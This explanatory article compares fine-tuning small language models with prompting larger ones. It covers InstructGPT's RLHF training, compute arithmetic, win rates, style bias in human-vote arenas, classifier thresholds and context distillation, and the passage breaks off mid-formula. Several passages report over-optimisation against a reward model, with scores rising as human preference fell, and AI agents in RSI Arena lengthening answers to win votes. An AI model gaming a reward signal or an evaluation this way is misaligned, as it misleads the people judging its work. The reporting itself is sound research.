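# When targeted fine-tuning of small models beats prompting much larger ones

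## What is being compared: prompting a large model and training a small one

Prompting and fine-tuning are the two main ways of fitting a language model to a particular job. Prompting steers a model through its input text without changing the model, while fine-tuning changes the model by training it further. The largest models respond so well to prompting that many users need nothing more, but a small model with the right fine-tuning sometimes does better than a much larger one that is only prompted. In the best-known case, from 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to those of its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The strength of such evidence depends on which models the researchers compared and how they defined "better".

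### Models and prompts

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

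A language model is first trained only to predict text. Developers run an enormous body of text through it to produce a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. It may well continue a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. All later training is called post-training, and the chat assistants most people know have had a lot of it.

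Brown and colleagues also defined the standard terms for prompting. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, which was as many as fit in the model's context window. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues found that larger models usually gained more from the examples than smaller ones did, which is one reason prompting suits large models. They also warned that zero-shot tests can be unfairly hard, because someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for example, still has to guess which columns to include.

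### Fine-tuning and its relatives

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. In 2020 this usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To* that 100 or fewer can be enough for some applications. He also thinks about three-quarters of the teams he sees fine-tuning could manage with something simpler.

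*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the range of behaviour a fixed model already has, and fine-tuning as a way to change that range. A tuned model still needs a prompt, but often a much shorter one. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) describe a system at the tutoring company Preply that marks the grammar in learners' sentences. Their prompt for GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, was 3,810 tokens of definitions, rules and examples, while the prompt for the small model they trained to do the same job was 375 tokens.

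Three other methods come up constantly in this literature.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings. The language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before both steps.

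Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small add-on, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. This reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning and lets one base model serve many tasks, with a different add-on for each.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Preply's small model learned from annotations that GPT-5.4 wrote or revised, after automatic checks removed the malformed ones.

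### The four cells

Suppose a furniture shop wants to sort customer complaints into delivery, damage, refund, staff and other. It has house rules that an outsider would not guess, such as counting a wardrobe that arrives late and scratched as damage. Its staff have already sorted 5,000 complaints by hand. The shop can use a small model or a large one, and it can prompt or fine-tune either, which gives four combinations. The percentages of complaints that each combination sorts correctly are invented.

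| | Prompted with the house rules | Tuned on the 5,000 sorted complaints |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 60%: misses exceptions, and sometimes writes a paragraph in place of a category | 93%: has seen hundreds of borderline cases |
| **Large model** | 88%: follows the written rules, stumbles where the staff never wrote one down | Not tried |

The comparison runs diagonally across the table, from the small tuned model at 93 per cent to the large prompted one at 88. The models differ in both size and training, so neither difference alone can explain the five-point gap. Reading along the top row isolates the effect of training, and reading down the left-hand column isolates the effect of size. The shop can now sort its post more accurately and at lower cost, but this result does not show that a small model beats a large one when both have the same training. If the shop tuned the large model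 too, that model might reach 96 per cent.

Published studies differ in how many of the cells they fill. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), on the scoring of student essays, fills the top row with a single 8-billion-parameter model, which had an F1 score of 0.222 when prompted and 0.353 when tuned (F1 combines how many of a model's findings are right with how many of the right ones it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1). Celikik and colleagues fill three cells, since they tuned no large model. On a sample of ordinary lesson traffic, and by their strictest criterion, their 0.8-billion-parameter model found 0.2 per cent of the correct annotations before tuning and 85 per cent after it, against 76 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two large models they prompted. Ouyang and colleagues fill all four cells, since they put GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters through the same training.

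The fourth cell often stays empty for practical reasons. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers may tune it, and a team that wants to save money has little reason to pay for tuning the expensive option. The limited evidence mostly favors the larger model. Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2024 study of how fine-tuning scales, in which starting from a larger base model improved results more than collecting extra training examples did. But Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tuned five models of between 360 million and 3 billion parameters to extract relations between people, places and things from text, and found only marginal gains from scale in their cleanest comparison of sizes. At Preply, the 0.8-billion model slightly outperformed a 4-billion one, but the two had different prompts and training settings. Neither of these last two results involves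 models large enough to show how well a tuned frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day) would perform.

Christou and Tsoumakas's best model under a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.83 on general text, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They say explicitly that this does not mean small models are intrinsically stronger. RoBERTa, a much older kind of language model, also beat both frontier models once it was tuned on the task, which suggests that the advantage came from training on the task.

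The prompted condition also varies between comparisons. GPT-3 in 2022 was a base model with no training in following instructions, so even modest post-training could improve on it a lot. GPT-5.4 had already been through extensive post-training, so "prompted" means only that nobody has trained it further for the task in hand. The quality of the prompt matters too. Christou and Tsoumakas gave the frontier models a minimal zero-shot prompt, which is a fairly weak baseline compared with Preply's long prompt, written for a working product.

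### Two rules for computation

The compute needed to train and run a model can be estimated from N, its number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens it trains on. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so running it takes about 2N operations per token. Training uses the same forward calculation, then a backward one that works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

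GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

A small model can take more computation to train than a much larger one. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, that took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than twice the figure for GPT-3. Fine-tuning adds very little to this. If the shop's 5,000 complaints average 200 tokens each, one pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one 15-millionth of the original training.

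To process a 200-token complaint, the small tuned model uses a 100-token prompt, so it reads 300 tokens at 16 billion operations each, or about 4.8 × 10¹² operations. A 175-billion-parameter model prompted with 3,000 tokens of house rules reads 3,200 tokens at 350 billion operations each, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The large model therefore needs more than 200 times as much computation, with a factor of 22 due to its size and a factor of nearly 11 due to its longer prompt.

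Actual bills follow this arithmetic only loosely, because providers can store the processed form of a repeated prompt and prices include much besides computation. Preply, for example, measured a saving of about 16-fold. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the 2N rule should count only those, because they set the running cost. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

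### "Small" and "much larger"

Researchers don't agree on where to draw the line between small and large models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to be practical for a single user, and estimates that most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition in 2025. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses a range of 1 to 12 billion, with some models up to about 20 billion, and Ng sets the limit at roughly 13 billion. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) also records a relative definition, in which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of its time.

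A sensible upper limit for a "small" model is about 10 billion parameters, because an ordinary organisation can fine-tune a model below that size and run it on one graphics processor. "Much larger" can mean at least ten times the size of the small model. GPT-3 meets that definition when compared with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, since it is about 135 times as large.

Nobody outside the companies can do this division exactly for recent frontier models, because developers no longer publish parameter counts. Researchers infer a model's size from its price, how fast it produces text, and its place in a product range that might also include a "mini" and a "nano". Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that sizes inferred from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li instead asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, reasoning that facts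 take up room in the parameters. This method is even less precise, with an uncertainty of about a factor of three in either direction. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests how well models complete sentences from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and derives lower bounds of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4, 12 billion for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 billion for GPT-5.4 nano.

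This much uncertainty about model size hardly affects the Preply result, because GPT-5.4 is at least 139 times the size of the model that beat it if Nikolić's bound is right. It matters a lot when the prompted model is smaller. The best tuned model in *When Rubrics Change* performed about as well as GPT-5-mini, and no one can say with confidence that GPT-5-mini is ten times larger than an 8-billion-parameter model.

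### Four meanings of "better"

The furniture shop could prefer one model to another on four grounds. The first is preference, which it can measure by showing people two draft replies to a customer and counting which one they choose. The second is controllability, or how reliably a model keeps to a format, a rule, a style or a chosen balance of errors. If the shop's software accepts only the five category names, for example, the model must return one of them every time and add nothing. The third is accuracy on a narrow task, or how often the model picks the category that experienced staff would. The fourth is success at multi-step work, such as looking up the order, checking the guarantee, issuing the refund and then writing to the customer, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

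A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a single score can mix them. Before tuning, Preply's 0.8-billion-parameter model produced output that the software could not read on 75 to 92 per cent of test examples, so part of its large gain in accuracy came from learning the format. Quality ratings also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 99 per cent of the explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote for learners and 94 per cent of those from the small model. After human reviewers checked the verdicts, the rate for both was about 95 per cent.

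## Preference satisfaction: how a 1.3-billion-parameter model was preferred to GPT-3

Preference satisfaction is how often people choose one model's output over another's. Researchers usually report it as a win rate from blind comparisons, often scoring a tie as half a win. Suppose the furniture shop has its two models draft replies to 200 customers. Staff choose the small model's draft 110 times and the large model's 70 times, and call the other 20 pairs ties. The small model's win rate is (110 + 10) / 200, or 60 per cent.

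That win rate depends on the competing model, the prompts and the people choosing. Customers might choose differently from staff, and a better competing model would lower it. It also doesn't measure absolute quality, since both models might be promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer. OpenAI's 2022 result is a win rate too, so it depends on the same things.

### The precursor: summaries of Reddit posts

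OpenAI first got a small model to beat a much larger one this way on a single task, summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. Supervised fine-tuning taught models to imitate those summaries, including the bad ones. Labelers (paid workers who write or judge examples) then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train the models by RLHF.

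Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' own 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, 43 per cent of the time. This comparison is fairer in one respect than the later one against GPT-3, because the larger model was also trained for the task. But the smaller model benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal quantity of new, high-quality demonstrations for the supervised models. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from learning from labelers' comparisons and how much from the extra human effort.

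Length also explains part of the preference. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter models' advantage over supervised models of the same size. The reward model favoured length more than people did. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

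In the same project, optimising a little for a reward model's scores improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less, until the scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. A reward model is trained on only a limited range of text, and a model optimised too strongly for its scores will find outputs outside that range that score well without being good.

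### Training InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a test of whether they could spot harmful content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Customers had typed most of the prompts into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half the prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only 3.5 per cent asked for classification.

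In the first stage of training, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations produced a starting model. Labelers also wrote most of the prompts, because few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.

For another set of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

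loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training averages the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers in the order labelers would rank them.

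The last stage used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers or rankings attached. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, in steps small enough to keep training stable. To avoid the over-optimisation seen with the Reddit summaries, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

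r(x, y) − β log(p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x)), with β = 0.02.

Here p_new is the probability the model in training gives the answer, and p_start is the probability the supervised starting model gives it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the name "KL penalty". If training makes every token of a 100-token answer 1.5 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 40.5 and the penalty 0.81, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.81. Under the reward model's formula, a gain of that size means labelers would choose the new answer about 69 per cent of the time.

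Finally, alongside the PPO updates, the researchers kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's training data, as in its original training. They used eight times as many of these examples as reinforcement-learning answers. They did this to preserve abilities that the human feedback didn't exercise.

All three sizes of InstructGPT learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the smallest learned from scores produced by a model more than four times its size. Customers would never have to run the reward model, but the small model's performance depended partly on it.

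### What the labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues measured each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Plain GPT-3 did worst. A good few-shot prompt improved it considerably, supervised fine-tuning improved it more, and PPO more still. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

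To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the text with the highest reward model score was used. Two hours is a real attempt, but it is very little compared with the effort that went into the training data.

In direct comparisons at equal size (175 billion parameters), labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's outputs included made-up facts, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. Those percentages pool all three model sizes, so they can't be used to compare the reliability of the smallest InstructGPT with that of the largest GPT-3.

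The researchers also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions, using around a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4 per cent. Both versions were only about as good as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. The public collections consist largely of classification and short question-answering, which made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers wanted. This suggests that InstructGPT's much smaller training set worked better because it more closely resembled the tasks on which people judged the models.

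None of this took much computation compared with the original training. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Operations | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| PPO with the pretraining mix | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |
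| Original GPT-3 training | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |

The researchers concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

### The alignment tax

Training the models on human feedback to behave as people want made them worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that a high tax would tempt developers to leave capable models unaligned. The zero-shot scores below come from three academic tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. In SQuAD v2, it answers questions about a passage, and in DROP, it answers questions that often need arithmetic on figures in a passage.

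| Test (higher is better) | GPT-3, 175B | 175B after PPO, no pretraining mix | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, % correct | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD v2, F1 out of 100 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP, F1 out of 100 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |

PPO alone lowered the large model's SQuAD score by about 20 points. Mixing in the original training data recovered most of that loss, but little of the loss on DROP. Raising the KL penalty instead failed to restore the scores in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even at 100 times the usual strength.

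The last column matters most for comparing small and large models. Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it scored between 13 and 23 points below GPT-3 on every one of these reading comprehension tests. Most of that gap comes from size, since an untuned 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 also scored far below the large one, and training did not close it.

Results on truthfulness were similarly mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. By one automatic measure, 29.7 per cent of its answers were true, against 31.2 per cent for the untuned model. The same small model trained without the pretraining mix scored 54.6 per cent, so the mix, added to reduce the alignment tax, may have made the model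 less truthful. This evidence is weak, because the automatic scoring overstated the gains from PPO.

Researchers still try to manage the tax. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) plots win rate against average accuracy on general tests for models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters over five rounds of preference training. The aim is to raise the win rate as much as possible while losing as little accuracy as possible.

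### The opponent and the judges

Because GPT-3 was a base model, it often failed to follow plain instructions. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. People will usually prefer a model that attempts the task, whatever its size. No company now sells an untuned base model, like the one in the 2022 experiment, as its main assistant.

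Beating a base model has also become easy. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents a recent NVIDIA base model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and asked each to train it into the best assistant it could. The model had never learned to end its answers. All ten agents produced a working assistant within six days, and the one running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 hours of processor time.

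Most of the evaluations of InstructGPT came from the same contractors who had supplied the demonstrations and rankings used to train it, working from instructions that OpenAI wrote. To check whether this affected the results, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but weaker evidence of what the wider public would prefer, because the second group came through the same hiring companies. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The labelers were also judging responses to other people's requests, so they had to guess what the customer had wanted.

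Larger models still did better when trained the same way. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2 per cent of comparisons with the common baseline and was better than the 1.3-billion-parameter version. The summarisation work had also found that the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback was clearly better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

### Preferring the style

A year later, a different kind of fine-tuning showed how much human preference can differ from accuracy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many groups trained open models on its outputs and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and a large collection of ChatGPT conversations from the web. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to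 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes all ties, so it is higher than an ordinary win rate.

Results on factual tests were very different. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia.

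| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples like the test questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation had made the models less accurate, though crowd workers rated them highly. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model did the same 13 per cent of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained the advantages of a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

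Gudibande and colleagues show that non-specialists comparing two confident, tidy answers can miss large differences in accuracy. They do not show that every preference for a small tuned model is a preference for style, because their models learned by copying answers, with no reward from human rankings, and their crowd workers were not specialists. The third row of the table is more encouraging for small models, since narrow training on the right kind of question brought the 13-billion-parameter model within four points of ChatGPT.

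Experience with evaluation doesn't remove the problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of judging chatbot answers. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable, and the density hid factual errors from them.

### Style in current rankings

The public leaderboards that rank models by human votes now try to correct for this. Visitors to these sites, known as arenas, type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote. The site turns the votes into ratings using the same logistic curve as InstructGPT's reward model, so a fixed gap in rating corresponds to a fixed expected win rate. A correction called style control adds terms to the formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text, and estimates how much each one sways voters. The resulting ratings estimate how the models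 would compare if their answers looked alike. Arena.ai, the best-known of these sites, has used style control by default since May 2025.

The correction can be large. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57 per cent when the two answers were nearly equal in length, and 81 per cent when one was more than about seven times as long as the other. Before style control, NVIDIA's tuned version of the base model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 points to 1,161. After style control, they scored 1,094 and 1,095. A 100-point gap on this scale means an expected win rate of 64 per cent for the higher-rated model.

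Style has less effect on the overall ranking when many models are compared. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, a French arena. Ratings with and without a correction for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, so strong models mostly kept their high ratings. The correction still changed the ratings of 87 models by a statistically significant amount, lowering those of heavy users of formatting and raising those of several more concise models. Presentation may therefore explain a lead of a few points, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

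Studies agree less about which features sway people. In the French data, bold text was the formatting feature most strongly linked with votes. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting. Huang and colleagues found that lists and bold text influenced votes more than length did in their first round of voting, but much less than length did in their second, so the answer may depend on the voters and the questions.

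Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since it may contain more useful information. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built answers at different levels of quality for 30 tasks, and always choosing the longer answer would have identified the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Human judges picked the better answer in only 66.9 per cent of comparisons, so they were not simply choosing by length. They did only slightly better when the difference in length was larger, and no better than average in the pairs with the largest differences. Applying style control to data like these would remove real differences in quality along with the effect of padding.

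The second stage of *RSI Arena* shows how quickly feedback can raise human ratings. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After retraining, the lowest-rated model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in answer length, so agents found more than one way to please voters. Across the ten models, the median benchmark gain was only 2 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. Gains in human ratings had no clear relationship to gains on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19).

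Many tests of small preference-tuned models now replace human voters with a large language model, which has its own biases. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's ratings of their imitation models followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) examines how far preference training can improve a small model relative to a larger one in the same family. It tests both on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, and reports the win rate with and without a correction for length. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also the small model's teacher during training and one of the two opponents. A small model could therefore do well by learning what GPT-4o favors, and a separate human panel would be needed to check whether people favor it too.

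## Controllability: getting a model to keep to a format, a rule and a threshold

A judge comparing two answers may not notice that one exceeds a word limit, and can't tell whether the model would answer the same way tomorrow. Keeping to a limit and answering consistently are both part of controllability, which also differs from accuracy. The furniture shop's model could correctly recognise a complaint about damage and still reply in a format that the shop's software can't use.

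Someone running such a system needs four things from it:

- it keeps to the required format or constraint;
- it does so consistently over millions of calls;
- the operator can set the balance between false positives (flagging something harmless) and false negatives (missing something that matters);
- the operator can change the rule at short notice.

Fine-tuning helps with format, consistency and the balance of errors, while prompting is usually much better for changing a rule quickly.

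### Formats and consistency

Training a model on thousands of outputs in one format makes any other format improbable. This training fixed the unreadable output of Preply's small model, and InstructGPT kept to explicit constraints, such as a length limit, more often than GPT-3 did. But format alone is now a weak reason to train a model, because the software that runs a model can block every token that would break the format. A prompted model will then always return one of the shop's five categories, though it may be the wrong one.

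Consistency is harder, because small failure rates add up. A system that handles 2,000 items a minute and gets 99.9 per cent right still makes 2,880 mistakes a day. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that earlier research found with both prompting and fine-tuning for content moderation, which means deciding whether posts break a site's rules. Prompted models gave different verdicts after small changes to a policy's wording. Fine-tuned models were sometimes arbitrary too, since repeating the training with a different random seed changed some of their decisions. An operator who trains a model once and keeps it avoids the second problem until the next retraining.

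Consistency also depends on who controls the model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Customers then have to test their prompts on a replacement, which may respond differently. Anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can keep it unchanged for as long as they like, whether they prompt it or fine-tune it.

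### Setting a threshold

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so an operator can use more than its most probable answer. Suppose a prompt asks whether a property listing breaks a rule, and the answer must be "yes" or "no". The operator reads the logarithms of the two probabilities, which many systems call logprobs. If they are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no", the probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.30, and the listing's score is

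p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67.

The division removes the effect of the probability the model gave to other tokens. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks every listing that scores above it. To choose well, they need listings with known answers, so they can count the errors at each threshold. Precision is the share of blocked listings that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking listings that the system blocked. In these invented results, 100 of 1,000 test listings break the rule.

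| Threshold | Listings blocked | Correctly blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 95 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 88 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 72 | 96% | 72% |

A site operator who wants to avoid blocking honest customers might set the threshold at 0.8, while one screening for threats of violence might set it at 0.3. Changing the threshold requires no further training.

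Setting a threshold requires access to the model's probabilities, which an untuned open-weight model also provides. Fine-tuning makes the scores more useful because more of the rule-breaking listings score above the innocent ones. Many closed models return only a verdict, so their operators can ask for more caution in the prompt but can't easily control how much more they get.

The score also doesn't reliably estimate the chance that a listing breaks the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite evidence that moderation models are often overconfident about content unlike their training data. A threshold chosen on last year's listings may therefore give a different balance of errors on this year's.

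### Airbnb's classifier

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by the Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, compares the two approaches on a working product, a classifier that screens content for breaches of the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. The classifier runs thousands of times a minute and must answer within 200 milliseconds, because content can't appear on the site until it has been screened. False positives are harmful because they stop legitimate content from being published.

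The engineers fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples. They then tested it against larger models on 10,000 weighted examples that were not in its training data. Unless they state otherwise, they gave every model the same prompt of about 400 words.

| Model | F1 | Median response time | Cost at thousands of requests a minute |
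|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B, prompted only | 0.563 | 35 ms | One rented GPU |
| Gemma4-E2B, fine-tuned | 0.902 | 35 ms | One rented GPU |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted only | 0.88 | About 900 ms | About 100 times as much |

GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 combines a precision of 0.82 with a recall of 0.96. At those rates, for every 1,000 violations it would catch 960 and also block about 210 legitimate items. That is the wrong balance for Airbnb, and because the model returned only a verdict, the engineers could not adjust the balance without rewriting the prompt. Speed was also a problem, as the slowest 1 per cent of its answers took several seconds, while 99 per cent of the tuned model's arrived within about 85 milliseconds.

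Adding 2,700 words of definitions, worked examples and common false positives to the prompt raised the closed generative models' accuracy by one to three points, to roughly the level of the tuned model. Airbnb's case for fine-tuning therefore rests mainly on speed, cost and the adjustable threshold. Even the threshold doesn't always require fine-tuning, because Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability without it. Jev was the most accurate untuned model to answer in under 100 milliseconds, though less accurate than Airbnb's tuned model.

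The company tested its own system, built with its own fine-tuning software, on data that outsiders can't examine. It reported the small model's F1 at the threshold that scored best on the test examples, an advantage unavailable to a model that gives a fixed verdict. This probably made little difference, since Gibson and Elmalaha say other measures ranked the models almost identically. They also did not report tuning any of the large closed models, so the comparison is again between a small tuned model and large prompted ones.

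Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, the prompted frontier models were cheaper, because the GPU running a fine-tuned model costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The paper also recommends prompting for tasks that change from week to week.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Airbnb needed a very large set of examples, but an operator who already has a good prompt can instead train a model to behave as if the prompt were always there, a method called context distillation. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had written a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt worked, but it took up room in the context window and used computation every time it was included.

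Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt makes similar text more probable, but the aim is to change what the model writes after the prompt. For example, if a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns that such lists are common, but does not predict that a new text will start with 64.

Let C be the prompt, X any other text, p₀ the original model, and p_θ the model in training, whose parameters are θ. Context distillation minimises

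L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

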